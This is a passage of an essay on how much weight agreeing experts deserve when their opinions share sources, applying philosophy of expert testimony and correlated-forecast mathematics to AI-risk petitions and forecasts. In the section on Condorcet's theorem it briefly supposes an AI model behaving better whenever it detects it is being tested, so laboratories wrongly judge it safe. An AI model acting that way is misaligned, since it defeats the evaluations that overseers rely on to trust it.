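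The corrected version seems about right. Yudkowsky identified a problem that many leading AI researchers later took seriously. That is a good reason to read his arguments, but not to share his near-certainty. His two most similar predictions, about nanotechnology and his own team's AI, were wrong, and nobody has shown that his later forecasts are well calibrated.

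## Do many agreeing experts count for more than one?

Some researchers who worry about AI risk learned the arguments from Yudkowsky. An outsider who hears the same warning from him and ten of these researchers has to decide whether to count eleven expert opinions, one, or something in between. Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades, mostly with examples unrelated to AI.

### Goldman's argument

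Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as accurate as he is, so a rule that gives weight to every reliable person would give weight to each disciple. Goldman thinks this would be a mistake.

He uses Bayes' rule to show why. Let H be the claim, L the event that the leader endorses it, and F the event that a follower endorses it. P(L | H) means the probability of L if H is true. By the rules of probability, the likelihood ratio for both endorsements is a product:

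P(L and F | H) / P(L and F | not H) = [P(L | H) / P(L | not H)] × [P(F | L and H) / P(F | L and not H)]

The left-hand bracket is the leader's own likelihood ratio, and the right-hand bracket is what the follower adds. A follower who always agrees with the leader does so with probability 1 whether H is true or false, so the right-hand bracket is 1/1 = 1.

If a less devoted follower repeats only 40% of the leader's opinions, depending on her mood, her bracket is 0.4/0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" if they are equally likely to agree with a claim the leader has endorsed whether it is true or false. An outsider who has already counted the leader should give no weight to such people, however many there are.

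The argument also needs a premise about what outsiders can assume. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to. Goldman replied that two people in the same field very often share the influence of a third expert, even if neither has influenced the other, so independence is a poor default.

A follower's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the leader is right than when he is wrong. This can happen if she reaches her view separately, as a second eyewitness does, or if she starts from the leader's reasons, looks for objections he never considered, and agrees only after answering them. If she accepts all his correct claims and catches half of his mistakes, she is twice as likely to agree when he is right, so her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2.

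Goldman accepts that near-unanimity among experts may be good evidence if they are somewhat independent of one another. But he would let a small group outweigh a larger one if the smaller group's members were more reliable and more independent. Creationists, for example, would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

### Coady's objection

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is "not in general true" and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. According to *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese overview of the debate, the argument assumes that the probabilities stay constant when the outsider learns about the follower. Coady points out that these probabilities measure what it is reasonable for the outsider to believe, so new evidence can change them. For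 example, if sensible people who know a meteorologist's record accept her forecast, the outsider learns that she is probably a good meteorologist. Those people may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at predicting the weather themselves.

Suppose an outsider thinks a leader is equally likely to be good or useless. A good leader endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a useless leader endorses half of each. The leader's endorsement is then about 2.3 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false (0.7/0.3). A follower would choose this leader with probability 0.8 if he is good and 0.2 if he is useless, and she then repeats whatever he endorses. The two endorsements together are about 4.6 times as likely if the claim is true (0.41/0.09), so hers nearly doubles the strength of the evidence even though she never examines any claims.

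More followers who separately chose the leader in this way would push the ratio towards 9, the ratio for a leader the outsider already knows to be good (0.9/0.1). They could never push it past 9, because their choices are evidence only about whether the leader is good.

Goldman's formula still holds in this example. From the outsider's point of view, the follower agrees with the leader 59% of the time if the claim is true and only 30% of the time if it is false, because good leaders attract her more and endorse mostly true claims. So she doesn't fit Goldman's definition of a non-discriminating reflector, even though she copies without checking. Coady's objection does refute the looser idea that people who copy add nothing, which is probably what most readers take from the guru story.

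Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive for climate science. Climate scientists can tell who is good at their subject. If most of them accept that people are warming the planet, a layperson has a strong reason to believe it, even if many rely on a few colleagues.

Alexandra is less convinced by Coady's similar defence of rumours, because people who share false beliefs tend to find the same false stories plausible. Workplace rumours are often accurate, but colleagues have a stake in the truth and can learn who is reliable. Similar limits apply to choosing a leader. People who trust a bad meteorologist find out within days, but those who trust a bad forecaster of human extinction may never find out, and may have chosen him because they already shared his outlook.

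### Lackey's careful followers

Jennifer Lackey defends followers differently in her 2013 chapter in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*. She calls a belief completely dependent on a source if it rests on that source alone, and partially dependent if it also rests on something else, such as the believer's own expertise. She thinks partially dependent beliefs clearly keep some weight, so the dispute is about complete dependence.

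Even a completely dependent follower can be autonomous, in Lackey's terms, if she assesses how reliable the source is, watches for reasons to doubt it and compares what she hears with what she already knows. A non-autonomous follower accepts everything, as a very young child does from its parents. Alves and Posselt give the example of two food analysts who disagree about whether a pizza contained gluten. A third analyst, Abigail, did not see the test but sides with one of them, Catarina, because she knows Catarina's work and the finding fits what she knows about food analysis. Abigail's belief rests entirely on Catarina's word, but she would have rejected an absurd result, so on Lackey's view her agreement adds some support to Catarina's side.

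Lackey concludes that the number of people who agree can matter even when their opinions aren't independent. She argues that followers' opinions count if the followers are autonomous. Followers who aren't autonomous are too irrational to be the leader's equals, so on her view we can disregard them for their irrationality, without any special principle about dependence.

Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that this last step works only if "equals" means equally rational. A student who blindly copies a good neighbour's exam answers is irrational, but he is just as accurate as the neighbour. If we care about accuracy, as outsiders usually do, we still need to explain why the copied answer is worthless.

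### Barnett on predictable agreement

Barnett's main example is about telling male chickens from female ones. Dawn goes by how a chicken moves its head, and millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn judges a particular chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, an outsider should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions all use the same method and it is only as reliable as Dawn's. The millions count as one even if they have never met or copied one another and are all perfectly rational.

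According to Barnett, they count as one because anyone who knew how they worked could have been certain in advance that they would agree. He calls two opinions completely dependent in that case, and completely independent if they are conditionally independent, like the readings of the two thermometers.

If two students each answer correctly five times out of six, one student's answer justifies 83% confidence. A matching answer from the second student leaves confidence at 83% if it depends completely on the first answer, and raises it to 96% if it is independent. If the students' strengths differ so much that at least one of them is right on each question, they never agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement justifies 100% confidence.

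Predictable agreement can still be evidence. Two excellent experts agree most of the time because both are usually right. Their agreement loses value if we could have predicted it even supposing they were wrong. Unpredictable agreement can also be worthless. Barnett imagines a student who copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six on a die, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but he agrees with probability 5/6 whether the neighbour is right or wrong, so Goldman's formula gives a ratio of 1.

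A person's opinion can also depend on the opinions of a group. Someone who always adopts the majority view of three friends may be more accurate than any of them, but their opinion adds no evidence for a listener who has heard all three. Similarly, a commentator who adopts the median from the AI Impacts survey may hold a sensible view, but an outsider who has read the survey has already counted that evidence.

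Barnett can also account for the careful followers. If we don't know whether a student will judge his neighbour reliable, we learn something about her when he copies her answer. But once we know that he has checked her record and trusts her, the copied answer adds nothing, because his trust would be equally good evidence if he had missed the exam.

### A guru, two students and two strangers

All four philosophers would disregard disciples who never chose their guru and never question him. Thomas Kelly, whom Alves and Posselt quote, similarly says that the intellectual case for a religion does not improve when its followers have more children. If the disciples had instead tried several teachers and stayed with the one whose predictions kept coming true, Coady would give them some weight. Lackey would too if the disciples stayed alert for mistakes, and so would Barnett unless the outsider already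 knew how they had chosen their teacher. An outsider who can look up the guru's predictions has little need to rely on the disciples.

If two students recheck every step of their teacher's argument and accept his conclusion, Goldman and Lackey would both count their agreement as additional evidence, but it is harder to say how much. Barnett describes a class whose teacher explains some topics well and others confusingly, so the students tend to get the same problems wrong. Similarly, students who recheck an argument using their teacher's methods may find his slips but miss faults in the methods.

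Suppose half of the teacher's errors are slips and half come from faulty methods, and each student catches 80% of the slips but none of the other errors. If the students always accept his correct conclusions, the first student's agreement multiplies the odds that he is right by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The second's multiplies them by only about 1.15, because most errors that got past the first student will also get past the second. Lackey denies that the weight of an opinion depends on how independent it is, which is hard to reconcile with this example.

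Two strangers could both find Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* convincing without influencing each other, and still both be accepting whatever Bostrom says. Alves and Posselt think a novice has more reason to believe a new book if she hears from two specialists who have read it than if she hears from one, since each brings some expertise of their own. This seems right for the parts of a book that the specialists can check. But if neither can check a factual claim, the book remains the only source for it.

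*Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014) shows that a majority of equally competent experts need not be authoritative if they all rely on the same evidence, even if they judge it independently. One of Lahno's examples of evidence is a blood test for prostate cancer, which can also read high because of inflammation or a benign swelling. If three doctors correctly read the same high result, their agreement does nothing to rule out inflammation.

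### Should experts decide for themselves?

If dependent opinions are worth less, experts might help outsiders by deferring to one another less. Dellsén defends a version of this idea in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. He accepts that colleagues' opinions can shape what experts privately believe. But when they speak as experts, he thinks they should ideally say what they conclude from the evidence and arguments, including any that colleagues give them, and set aside the mere fact that a colleague holds a view. A patient who asks for a second opinion, for example, wants to know what the new doctor concludes from the symptoms and tests, not from the first doctor's diagnosis. Dellsén claims that this helps people who rely on what experts agree about, not that it makes any individual expert more accurate.

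A small example illustrates Dellsén's proof. Suppose two pairs of experts each consider 100 true claims and 100 false ones. In the autonomous pair, both experts accept the same 60 true claims and the same 10 false ones, so 86% of the claims they agree on are true. The experts in the dependent pair influence each other. Each accepts as many claims as their counterpart in the autonomous pair, but together they agree on 80 claims instead of 70. Dellsén assumes that the two pairs are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true, so the ten extra claims must all be false, and only 75% of the claims the dependent pair agrees on are true.

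Wright, in a 2024 paper in *Episteme*, objects that the result depends on this assumption. If we assume instead that the pairs are equally likely to agree on a *false* claim, the ten extra claims are all true, and the dependent pair does slightly better than the autonomous one, at 87.5%. Dellsén reasonably wanted to avoid comparing a knowledgeable group with an ignorant one, but either assumption would serve that purpose. Experts who talk to each other may spread a mistake, or each may supply a piece of the argument that the other was missing. Dellsén also gives a weaker condition that is enough for the proof, but it still requires the extra agreement to fall disproportionately on false claims.

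Wright nevertheless thinks independence is valuable, because a group that examines a claim from more critical viewpoints is less likely to agree on it by mistake. An expert who defers to a colleague withholds whatever only she might have noticed. Autonomy is not enough, though, because ten people with identical training who decide separately are in effect checking the same evidence ten times. Three specialists in the inner workings of neural networks might separately conclude that a company can control its AI system without considering that someone could steal it. A computer security expert would be more likely to think of that.

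Wright's argument depends on how groups actually reason, so it could fail in some cases. For instance, a newcomer who knows little about the subject may bring a fresh viewpoint but no useful criticism.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Experts may reach the same conclusion by arguments that contradict each other. Suppose two researchers both expect an AI catastrophe, but each thinks the other is wrong about how it will happen. One expects a single system to suddenly outgrow all the others, and the other expects many systems to gradually take over the economy.

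An outsider initially gives each of the two stories a 10% probability and no catastrophe 80%. She thinks each expert has a 60% chance of picking the right answer out of these three and a 20% chance of picking each wrong one.

| What the outsider hears | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| One expert predicts the sudden version | 33% |
| A second expert copies the first | 33% |
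| A second expert independently predicts the gradual version | 43% |
| A second expert independently predicts the sudden version | 56% |

In this example, the experts' reasons are incompatible, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if both had independently found the same reason. But it is still stronger evidence than if one had copied the other, because the experts cannot simply be repeating each other.

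If a third expert then independently predicts no catastrophe, the outsider who has heard the two incompatible stories should go back to her original 20%, even though two of the three experts expect a catastrophe, because each of the three answers now has one supporter.

Counting votes on the reasons can give a different result from counting votes on the conclusion. Lahno discusses a committee that awards a fellowship only to candidates with both a good project and excellent publications. One member thinks the candidate has both, another approves only of the project, and the third only of the publications. Two of the three members therefore approve of the project and two approve of the publications, but only one would award the fellowship.

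Many differences between experts are milder than this. A researcher who worries mainly about engineered pandemics and one who worries mainly about losing control of AI can each accept that the other's danger is real, and then the dangers add up. Most of the worries that led people to sign the 2023 pause letter, such as fraud and job losses, were similarly compatible. But if experts keep agreeing on a conclusion while rejecting one another's reasons for it, they may have started from the conclusion. The conclusion could be a sound hunch based on long experience or a shared prejudice, and an outsider will struggle to tell which.

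### Questions about a group that agrees on AI risk

On Goldman's account, an outsider should ask what each member would have said if the group's leading thinkers had been wrong. Past disagreements are the best clue. Ben Garfinkel publicly criticised Yudkowsky's estimates, so when the two agree, Garfinkel is probably not just repeating him. This is harder to know about a researcher who has never disagreed with a mentor.

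If the members do defer to someone, Coady's objection is a reason to ask why they chose that person. "She correctly predicted what the 2025 models would be able to do" is a better answer than "everyone in my fellowship reads her". Lackey would also ask whether they still check that the person is reliable. A follower who can describe what would make them stop trusting the leader deserves more weight than one who can't.

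Barnett's account suggests trying to guess who signed a statement before reading the list. A signature adds little evidence if an outsider could have guessed it from the person's employer, teachers or reading, and would have guessed it even if the statement were false. Dean Ball's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* was harder to guess, because the year before he had criticised the call to prohibit superintelligence.

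Dellsén's distinction would be useful in surveys. Researchers could give one estimate based only on their own assessment of the evidence and another that takes their colleagues' opinions into account. If nine of ten researchers give 1% as their first estimate but all ten give 10% as their second, most of their agreement on 10% comes from deference.

By Wright's reasoning, an outsider should also ask which kinds of specialist have examined the claim. Machine learning researchers may all overlook the same facts about how armies, power companies or hospitals respond in an emergency, and a hundred more would probably overlook them too.

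## How much weight is lost when experts share sources?

Suppose 1,134 experts each estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and an outsider takes the average. If their errors are independent, the average will usually be much more accurate than a single estimate, because overestimates mostly cancel out underestimates. Errors from a shared source don't cancel, so if every expert believes a book that exaggerates the danger by five percentage points, the average will be about five points too high, and asking another thousand of the book's readers won't correct it.

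### The effective number of experts

We can calculate the loss if all the experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors are equally correlated. Let v be the variance of each expert's error, which is its average squared size if nobody leans systematically high or low. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

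The variance of the sum of n errors contains n terms of size v, one for each expert, and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair of experts. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent experts would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, the number of independent experts who would carry as much information as the correlated group:

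m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). Clemen and Winkler remark that the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "tend to be remarkably low". Here the upper bound is 1/r, so if the correlation r is 0.1, any number of experts is worth at most ten independent ones.

| Experts | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
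|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,134 | 92 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say that an extra correlated expert usually adds surprisingly little. In the middle column, going from 100 experts to 1,134 adds less than one effective expert. A single new expert whose errors were unrelated to the others' would add one full effective expert, provided the outsider gave that person enough weight. So an outsider who has already heard from a hundred similar experts should look for a different kind of expert next, even a slightly less accurate one.

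### An illustration with 1,134 signatures

If each of the 1,134 first-day signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* were an estimate, and the errors in any two estimates had a correlation of 0.1, the list would provide as much evidence as about ten independent experts.

It may be more realistic to suppose that colleagues share errors and strangers don't. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 between people with the same employer and zero otherwise, with groups of 533, 330, 191 and 62 for the four largest employers and 18 unconnected people. The effective number for a plain average of all the estimates is then

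1,134² / [1,134 + 0.1 × (533×532 + 330×329 + 191×190 + 62×61)]

which is about 29. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that employers are independent of one another. With a correlation of just 0.05 between people at different companies, it falls to about 15.

A plain average is also not the best way to use such a list, because it lets the largest company dominate. On their own, Anthropic's 533 people are equivalent to 9.8 independent experts and Meta's 62 to 8.7. An outsider who weighted the groups accordingly could raise the total to about 56. But that total counts the 18 supposedly unconnected people as 18 independent experts, and *Pacing the Frontier* lists at least six of them at the same company, Thinking Machines.

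These results are illustrations, because nobody has measured r for this group and 0.1 is an assumption. The formula also applies to a sample that includes both high and low estimates, but a petition collects only people who agree with it. If the most worried employees were the most likely to sign, the signatories' average estimate would be too high, and correcting for correlation would not fix that.

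### When unanimity is a bad sign

Endorsements are usually yes-or-no, so suppose an outsider asks several experts whether they endorse a claim. There is a 20% chance that they all take the same answer from one shared source. Otherwise, they judge independently. Either way, each expert has a 0.7 probability of endorsing the claim if it is true and 0.35 if it is false, so a single endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2.

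If ten experts all endorse the claim, the ratio is

(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.35¹⁰) = 0.1626 / 0.0700

or about 2.3. If the outsider knew that the experts were independent, it would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The last column of this table assumes that the outsider started out thinking the claim 5% likely.

| Endorsements, with no refusals | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio if a source may be shared | Chance that a shared source decided |
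|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 39% |
| 4 | 16 | 4.0 | 78% |
| 6 | 64 | 3.3 | 92% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.3 | 98% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.0 | over 99.9% |

The ratio peaks at four endorsements and then falls towards 2. This outsider's confidence rises from 5% to 18% after four endorsements, then drops to 11% after ten.

The drop happens because unanimity is also evidence that the experts share a source. Ten independent experts would all endorse a true claim only about 3% of the time, and a false one about once in 36,000 times. Experts who share a source all endorse the claim whenever the source favours it, which happens far more often. By the tenth endorsement, the outsider should therefore be almost sure that they all come from a single source, in which case their combined ratio is only 2.

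Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, ask whether unanimous support can reduce confidence in this way, using witnesses who identify a suspect as one example. Derek Abbott, a co-author, explains in *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) that confidence is strong after three identifications, but further ones erode it because they make it more likely that the identification procedure is unreliable. He adds that it would be different if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, because we would then expect them all to recognise their kidnapper. Similarly, unanimous agreement among AI researchers is not suspicious when the question is easy, such as whether companies train language models on text.

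A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, also called *Too good to be true*, objects that the paper contains no data on real police line-ups. It accepts that the mathematics is interesting, but not that the result must apply to particular real cases. The same objection applies to the example of the ten experts, because the 20% chance of a shared source is made up. If that chance were 1%, the ratio would peak at about 23 after six endorsements and would still be about 10 after ten. Even a small chance of a shared source therefore makes unanimous agreement much weaker evidence, but how much weaker depends on a number that the outsider has to guess.

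The model also exaggerates the value of dissent. If nine experts endorse the claim and one refuses, the shared source can't have determined everyone's answer, so the ratio jumps to 236. In reality, a few people resist even a very influential book. If each expert follows the shared source only 90% of the time and otherwise judges independently, a dissenter makes the others only slightly more credible. The ratio is then about 5 for nine endorsements and one refusal, compared with about 3.5 for ten endorsements.

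Unanimity is suspicious in a survey or an expert panel, where an outsider can see refusals too, but not in a petition, which leaves out the people who refused. The 2023 letter that called on OpenAI's board to resign is a partial exception, because nine out of ten colleagues took the same side within days. A common cause, such as fear for the company's future, is a more likely explanation than hundreds of separate assessments of the board.

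### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for trusting large groups is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It makes three assumptions:

- There are two possible answers, one of which is correct.
- Each voter is right with the same probability, which is greater than one half, whichever answer is correct.
- The votes are independent once we fix which answer is correct.

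The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that common causes can still make the votes correlated. Voters may have heard the same witness, learned the same methods, or sat in the same hot room. If there is a 20% chance that a single source decides every vote, and that source is right 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy can't rise above 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 92%.

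In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) consider a jury whose members never influence one another but all see the same evidence. In their example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If we know that the defendant is innocent and the first ten jurors have voted to convict, we should expect the eleventh to vote the same way, because the evidence must be misleading. Adding jurors makes the majority less likely to misread the evidence but doesn't improve the evidence itself, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence, properly interpreted, points to the truth.

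Suppose the evidence points to the truth nine times out of ten, and each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. One vote for "guilty" has a likelihood ratio of 1.9, three votes have 5.3 and ten have almost 9. The ratio can never exceed 9, which is the ratio for a perfect reading of the evidence. An outsider who started with a 5% probability of guilt could therefore never get past 32%. Dietrich and List note that even a unanimous jury of ten million might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

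Extra votes never reduce confidence here, but they eventually do in the model with ten experts. This is because these jurors are certain to share their evidence, so we learn nothing new about that when they all agree.

If we treat the shared evidence as fixed, jurors' votes may be independent, but when that evidence is misleading, most jurors will be wrong. They then lack the better than even chance of being right that Condorcet's conclusion requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It describes a revised theorem that assumes only that circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. Under this assumption, accuracy still rises with group size but levels off below certainty.

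A group's judgment could keep improving as it grows if every new member brought new evidence, but separate tests can still share a flaw. If several chemists each test the same liquid, for example, its acidity might spoil every test in the same way. AI researchers can also run new experiments, but if a model behaves better whenever it detects that it is being tested, a hundred laboratories could all wrongly conclude that it is safe.

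### Correlated beliefs are not correlated errors

The main objection to discounting agreement is that good experts should agree, because they have seen and understood the same good evidence. Treating their agreement as a sign of dependence would penalise them for being right. For example, Barnett's two students, who are each right five times out of six, must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time.

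The objection is right that experts' opinions are correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects several measurements. In one, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine were given the same five pieces of information and forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

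The formula requires the correlation between experts' errors, which can be zero even when their assessments have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose doctors assess how ill various patients are. The patients' true condition has a variance of 4, and each doctor adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Each doctor's assessments then have a variance of 5, of which 4 comes from the patients, so two doctors' assessments have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8. Because their errors are uncorrelated, averaging a hundred doctors would reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.01. Putting 0.8 into the formula would wrongly imply that any number of doctors is worth at most 1.25 independent ones.

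Broomell and Budescu nevertheless conclude from the high correlations that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. This can be true if the measure is how closely the group's average tracks the truth, as theirs is. In the example, one doctor's assessments already have a squared correlation of 0.8 with the patients' true condition, so a large group could raise it only to 1. But removing nearly all the error could matter a lot to an outsider who needs to know how ill one particular patient is.

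A low correlation between experts' opinions doesn't prove that their insights are independent, either. Broomell and Budescu model each opinion as a weighted combination of pieces of information plus random noise. More noise lowers the correlation, so careless experts can look more independent than careful ones.

A group of experts may still be right even when their errors are correlated. The effective number compares the group with one of its members, but it doesn't measure how accurate that member is. A thousand astronomers who predict an eclipse from the same equations may provide little more evidence than one astronomer, but one astronomer's prediction is already reliable. Correlation matters more for AI catastrophe because outsiders have much less reason to think that any one expert's estimate is accurate.

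### Counting shared evidence once

An outsider can try to separate what the experts all know from what each has found out alone, rather than discounting everyone equally. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies a decision maker whose advisers are not independent because they share information. The principle is to count the shared information once and each adviser's private information separately.

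Suppose ten researchers estimate how often an AI model disobeys an instruction. They have all seen the same 90 tests, in which the model disobeyed 9 times. Each has also run 10 private tests, in which the model disobeyed twice on average. Each researcher pools the 100 results they know about, so the average of their ten estimates is 11%.

This figure rests on only 190 tests, 90 shared and 100 private, though an outsider who treated the researchers as independent would count 1,000. The model disobeyed in 9 of the shared tests and 20 of the private ones, so the best estimate is 29/190, or about 15%. The average is too low because every researcher included the 90 shared tests, which gave those tests 90% of the weight when they should have had 47%.

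The correct answer could even be higher than all ten estimates if no researcher saw more than four failures in their private tests, in which case an outsider who only averages the estimates would never reach it.

In this example, the estimates share 90 of the 100 tests behind each one, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The formula gives an effective number of 1.1 for the plain average. If the outsider also learns the result of the shared tests, and so can work out what the private tests showed, the effective number rises to 1.9. Learning what the experts have in common recovers some of the lost information, so experts have good reason to publish what they relied on along with their conclusions. However, arguments about AI risk are much harder to separate than test results.

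If all ten researchers relied only on the shared tests, they would have no private information for the outsider to recover. Their common answer could still be very accurate if the tests were numerous and well designed. The outsider should then judge the tests and ignore the number of people who cite them.

### Likely shared sources in AI risk

The most obvious shared sources for people who worry about AI risk are founding texts such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's early writing. Forecasts also depend on a small number of models and measurements. For example, anyone who puts their own probabilities on the steps in Carlsmith's argument will also miss any step he left out. Forecasters who extrapolate METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete will all predict dates that are too early if those tasks are easier than real work. Even forecasters who watch different indicators,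 such as test scores and spending on computers, may not be independent, because those indicators have risen together and could both be poor guides to whether AI will escape human control.

Researchers also rely on many of the same experiments, because few organisations can study the most advanced models before release and most researchers learn how those models behave from the same published tests. Sceptics share sources too, such as the long history of overconfident predictions about AI. If they all infer from this history that the current warnings are exaggerated, their agreement should count for less for the same reason.

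### Estimating the correlation

With about a thousand experts, the value of r matters far more than the exact number of experts. For a list of 1,134, raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the effective number of experts from 92 to ten, while doubling the list at 0.1 adds almost nothing. An earlier model, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, was similarly sensitive to the degree of dependence.

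The most direct method would be to collect experts' past forecasts and check how often their errors were in the same direction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, which suggests that their errors were correlated even across the two groups. But that result is based on four related questions, which are far too few to estimate the correlation, and errors about catastrophe could be more or less correlated.

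A survey of employees at AI companies could measure part of the correlation between their errors without waiting for any outcomes. If everyone estimates the probability of the same event, they share one right answer, so any difference between the companies' true averages must be error. Suppose individual estimates have a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points), of which 40 comes from differences between companies. Working at the same company then produces a correlation of 40/400 = 0.1. This estimate would be rough with only four large employers, and it would leave out any error that all the companies share, so the true correlation could be much higher.

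If a shared source such as METR corrected its measurements and half of all forecasters moved their dates within a month, that would be another clue that many had been relying on it.

If none of that is possible, an outsider could ask people who know the field to guess r. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found in experiments that training and experience with the subject somewhat improved people's assessments of correlations, as did averaging the answers one person gave by different methods. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging several people's assessments also helps, but that each extra person helps less. If the people guessing r for AI risk all came from the same research community, their guesses could share an error too, so it would be sensible to ask some sceptics.

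## What is an opinion worth when it rests on someone else's?

The members of a group can base their opinions on the same source even if most of them have never read it. They may trust someone who read it, or someone who trusts a person who did. The longer this chain gets, the less the last person's opinion usually reveals about the evidence.

### Chains of trust

Suppose an outsider trusts A, who trusts B, who trusts C, and only C has examined the evidence. C judges it correctly 80% of the time. B ends up with C's conclusion 80% of the time and the opposite one otherwise, perhaps because he misunderstood her. A does the same with B's conclusion. Mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

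If the outsider could ask C directly, her endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. B is right if neither B nor C makes a mistake, or if both do, because the second mistake reverses the first. That happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A is right 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 60.8% of the time, so A's endorsement has a ratio of 0.608/0.392, or about 1.55. An outsider who starts at 5% should move to 17% after hearing from C, but only to about 7.5% after hearing from A.

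A step that is right 80% of the time is equivalent to one that passes on the truth 60% of the time and the result of a coin toss the other 40%. The chance of passing on the truth at every step is 0.6³, or about 22%, for three steps and 0.6% for ten.

This is too harsh on people who repeat a clear statement. If B and A each have a 99% chance of correctly passing on what they heard, A is right 79% of the time and the ratio is still 3.7. The evidence weakens much more when the claim changes along the way, for example if C thinks a catastrophe is possible under certain assumptions and the outsider hears that experts expect one.

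A chain can even improve an opinion if people recheck the work. If B corrects half of C's mistakes without adding any, he is right 90% of the time. If A then corrects half of the remaining mistakes, she is right 95% of the time, and her endorsement has a ratio of 19. (In practice, she would probably catch fewer than half.)

A commenter on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) says that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI was about to pass some threshold. These people believed it because smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so they had trusted a good source. But an outsider who counted a dozen separate forecasts would have counted Hassabis's forecast many times.

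### Information cascades

People can also end up relying on one another by watching what others choose. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone gets a tip, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person then gets an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip, which cancels out her own, so she goes by the 51% and picks A too. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

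Economists call this an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often cascades go wrong. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to endorse a claim that is initially as likely to be true as false. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and sees what earlier researchers decided but not why.

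1. The first researcher endorses the claim if her evidence supports it.
2. The second can infer her evidence from her decision. If his own evidence agrees with it, he does the same as she did. If not, the two cancel out, and we can assume that he follows his own.
3. If both endorsed the claim, the third knows of two pieces of evidence for it. Even if her own is against it, two outweigh one, so she endorses it regardless.
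4. The fourth knows that the third would have endorsed the claim anyway, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

Two initial refusals have the same effect in the other direction. If the first two researchers disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first.

The first two decisions are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one is right and the other wrong, the process restarts. So 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%, of cascades settle on the wrong answer. A cascade starts within the first ten decisions almost 99% of the time.

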